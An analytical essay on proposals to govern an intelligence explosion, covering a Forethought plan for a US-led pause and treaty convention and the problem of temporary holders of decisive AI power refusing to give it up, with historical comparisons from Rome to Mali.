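Some rules may be easier to write once people have a better idea of what AI can do. Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes that the United States promise to pause frontier development for a month when AI reaches a set threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by benchmarks for AI capability, investment and the wider economy. During the pause, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on problems that an intelligence explosion would make urgent. The treaties might cover limits on further AI development, new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers.

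Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal model weights. The United States would probably still make the final decisions. In return for waiting, it would face less risk of theft, attack or interruptions to its chip supply. AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing beforehand to stop work if the United States broke its promise.

The pause has to start before one country is so far ahead that other countries' threats no longer matter, but late enough for leaders to take the danger seriously. The right threshold will be hard to judge. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a benchmark based on automated programming might have triggered the pause too early. A commenter on the proposal also worried that governments could wait for an intelligence explosion that never came while slower dangers built up.

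A month is a short time to write treaties. Delegates in San Francisco took two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, even though the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. The Charter did not take effect until four months after they signed it. Forethought expects governments to do much of the work in advance, and would allow a longer pause if they needed it.

The plan also assumes that the leader is more than a month ahead. If its lead is three months and capability doubles every month, the leader starts with an eightfold advantage. A rival that secretly kept working would cut that advantage to fourfold during a one-month pause and eliminate it in three months. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. A joint pause would reduce the danger if each country could verify that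 the other had stopped.

### When temporary authority runs out

MacAskill's draft treaty for an allied project is also meant to be temporary. According to Forethought, members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years could be far too long in an intelligence explosion. Even if capability doubled only once a year, the system would be 32 times as capable after five years.

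The draft doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline, which would strongly affect how they bargain. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every new offer. If the keys stopped working, a member that wanted the system shut down could bring that about by refusing to agree. A compromise would be to let the holders continue existing uses but bar them from training a successor or using the system against anyone.

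Caretaker governments work roughly like this, since by convention they avoid major new commitments. Belgium had one for most of the 541 days it took to form a government after its June 2010 election. The caretaker government still sent fighter jets to Libya, with parliament's support. Someone would have to be able to enforce caretaker rules for an AI system, especially if the holders claimed an emergency.

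A more basic objection is that temporary holders of decisive power may refuse to give it up. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, and they normally left office within six months. They commanded citizen soldiers who expected to go home, but in the first century BC, Sulla and Caesar had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla became dictator without a time limit and later resigned, though nobody could have forced him to. Caesar became dictator for life. More recently, Mali's military rulers agreed in 2020 to an 18-month transition, but in 2025 they gave their leader a renewable five-year term without an election.

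These cases suggest that an expiry date works best when others could remove a holder who ignored it. A decisive AI system could end that protection, because its controllers might no longer need soldiers or foreign suppliers. Forethought replies that the United States might honour an agreement voluntarily, and that negotiators could include ways to enforce it, such as requiring all further AI development to go through an international collaboration. Requiring collaboration is more promising than gambling on goodwill, because other countries could demand it while Washington still needed them. But Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

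The best time to renegotiate is therefore before the system becomes decisive. Founders could tie the deadline to a level of capability as well as a date, and spread the hardware across several countries until the new terms took effect. The machines could also require new signatures from the incoming holders after the deadline. None of this would stop outgoing holders who had secretly copied the weights and had enough chips of their own to run them.
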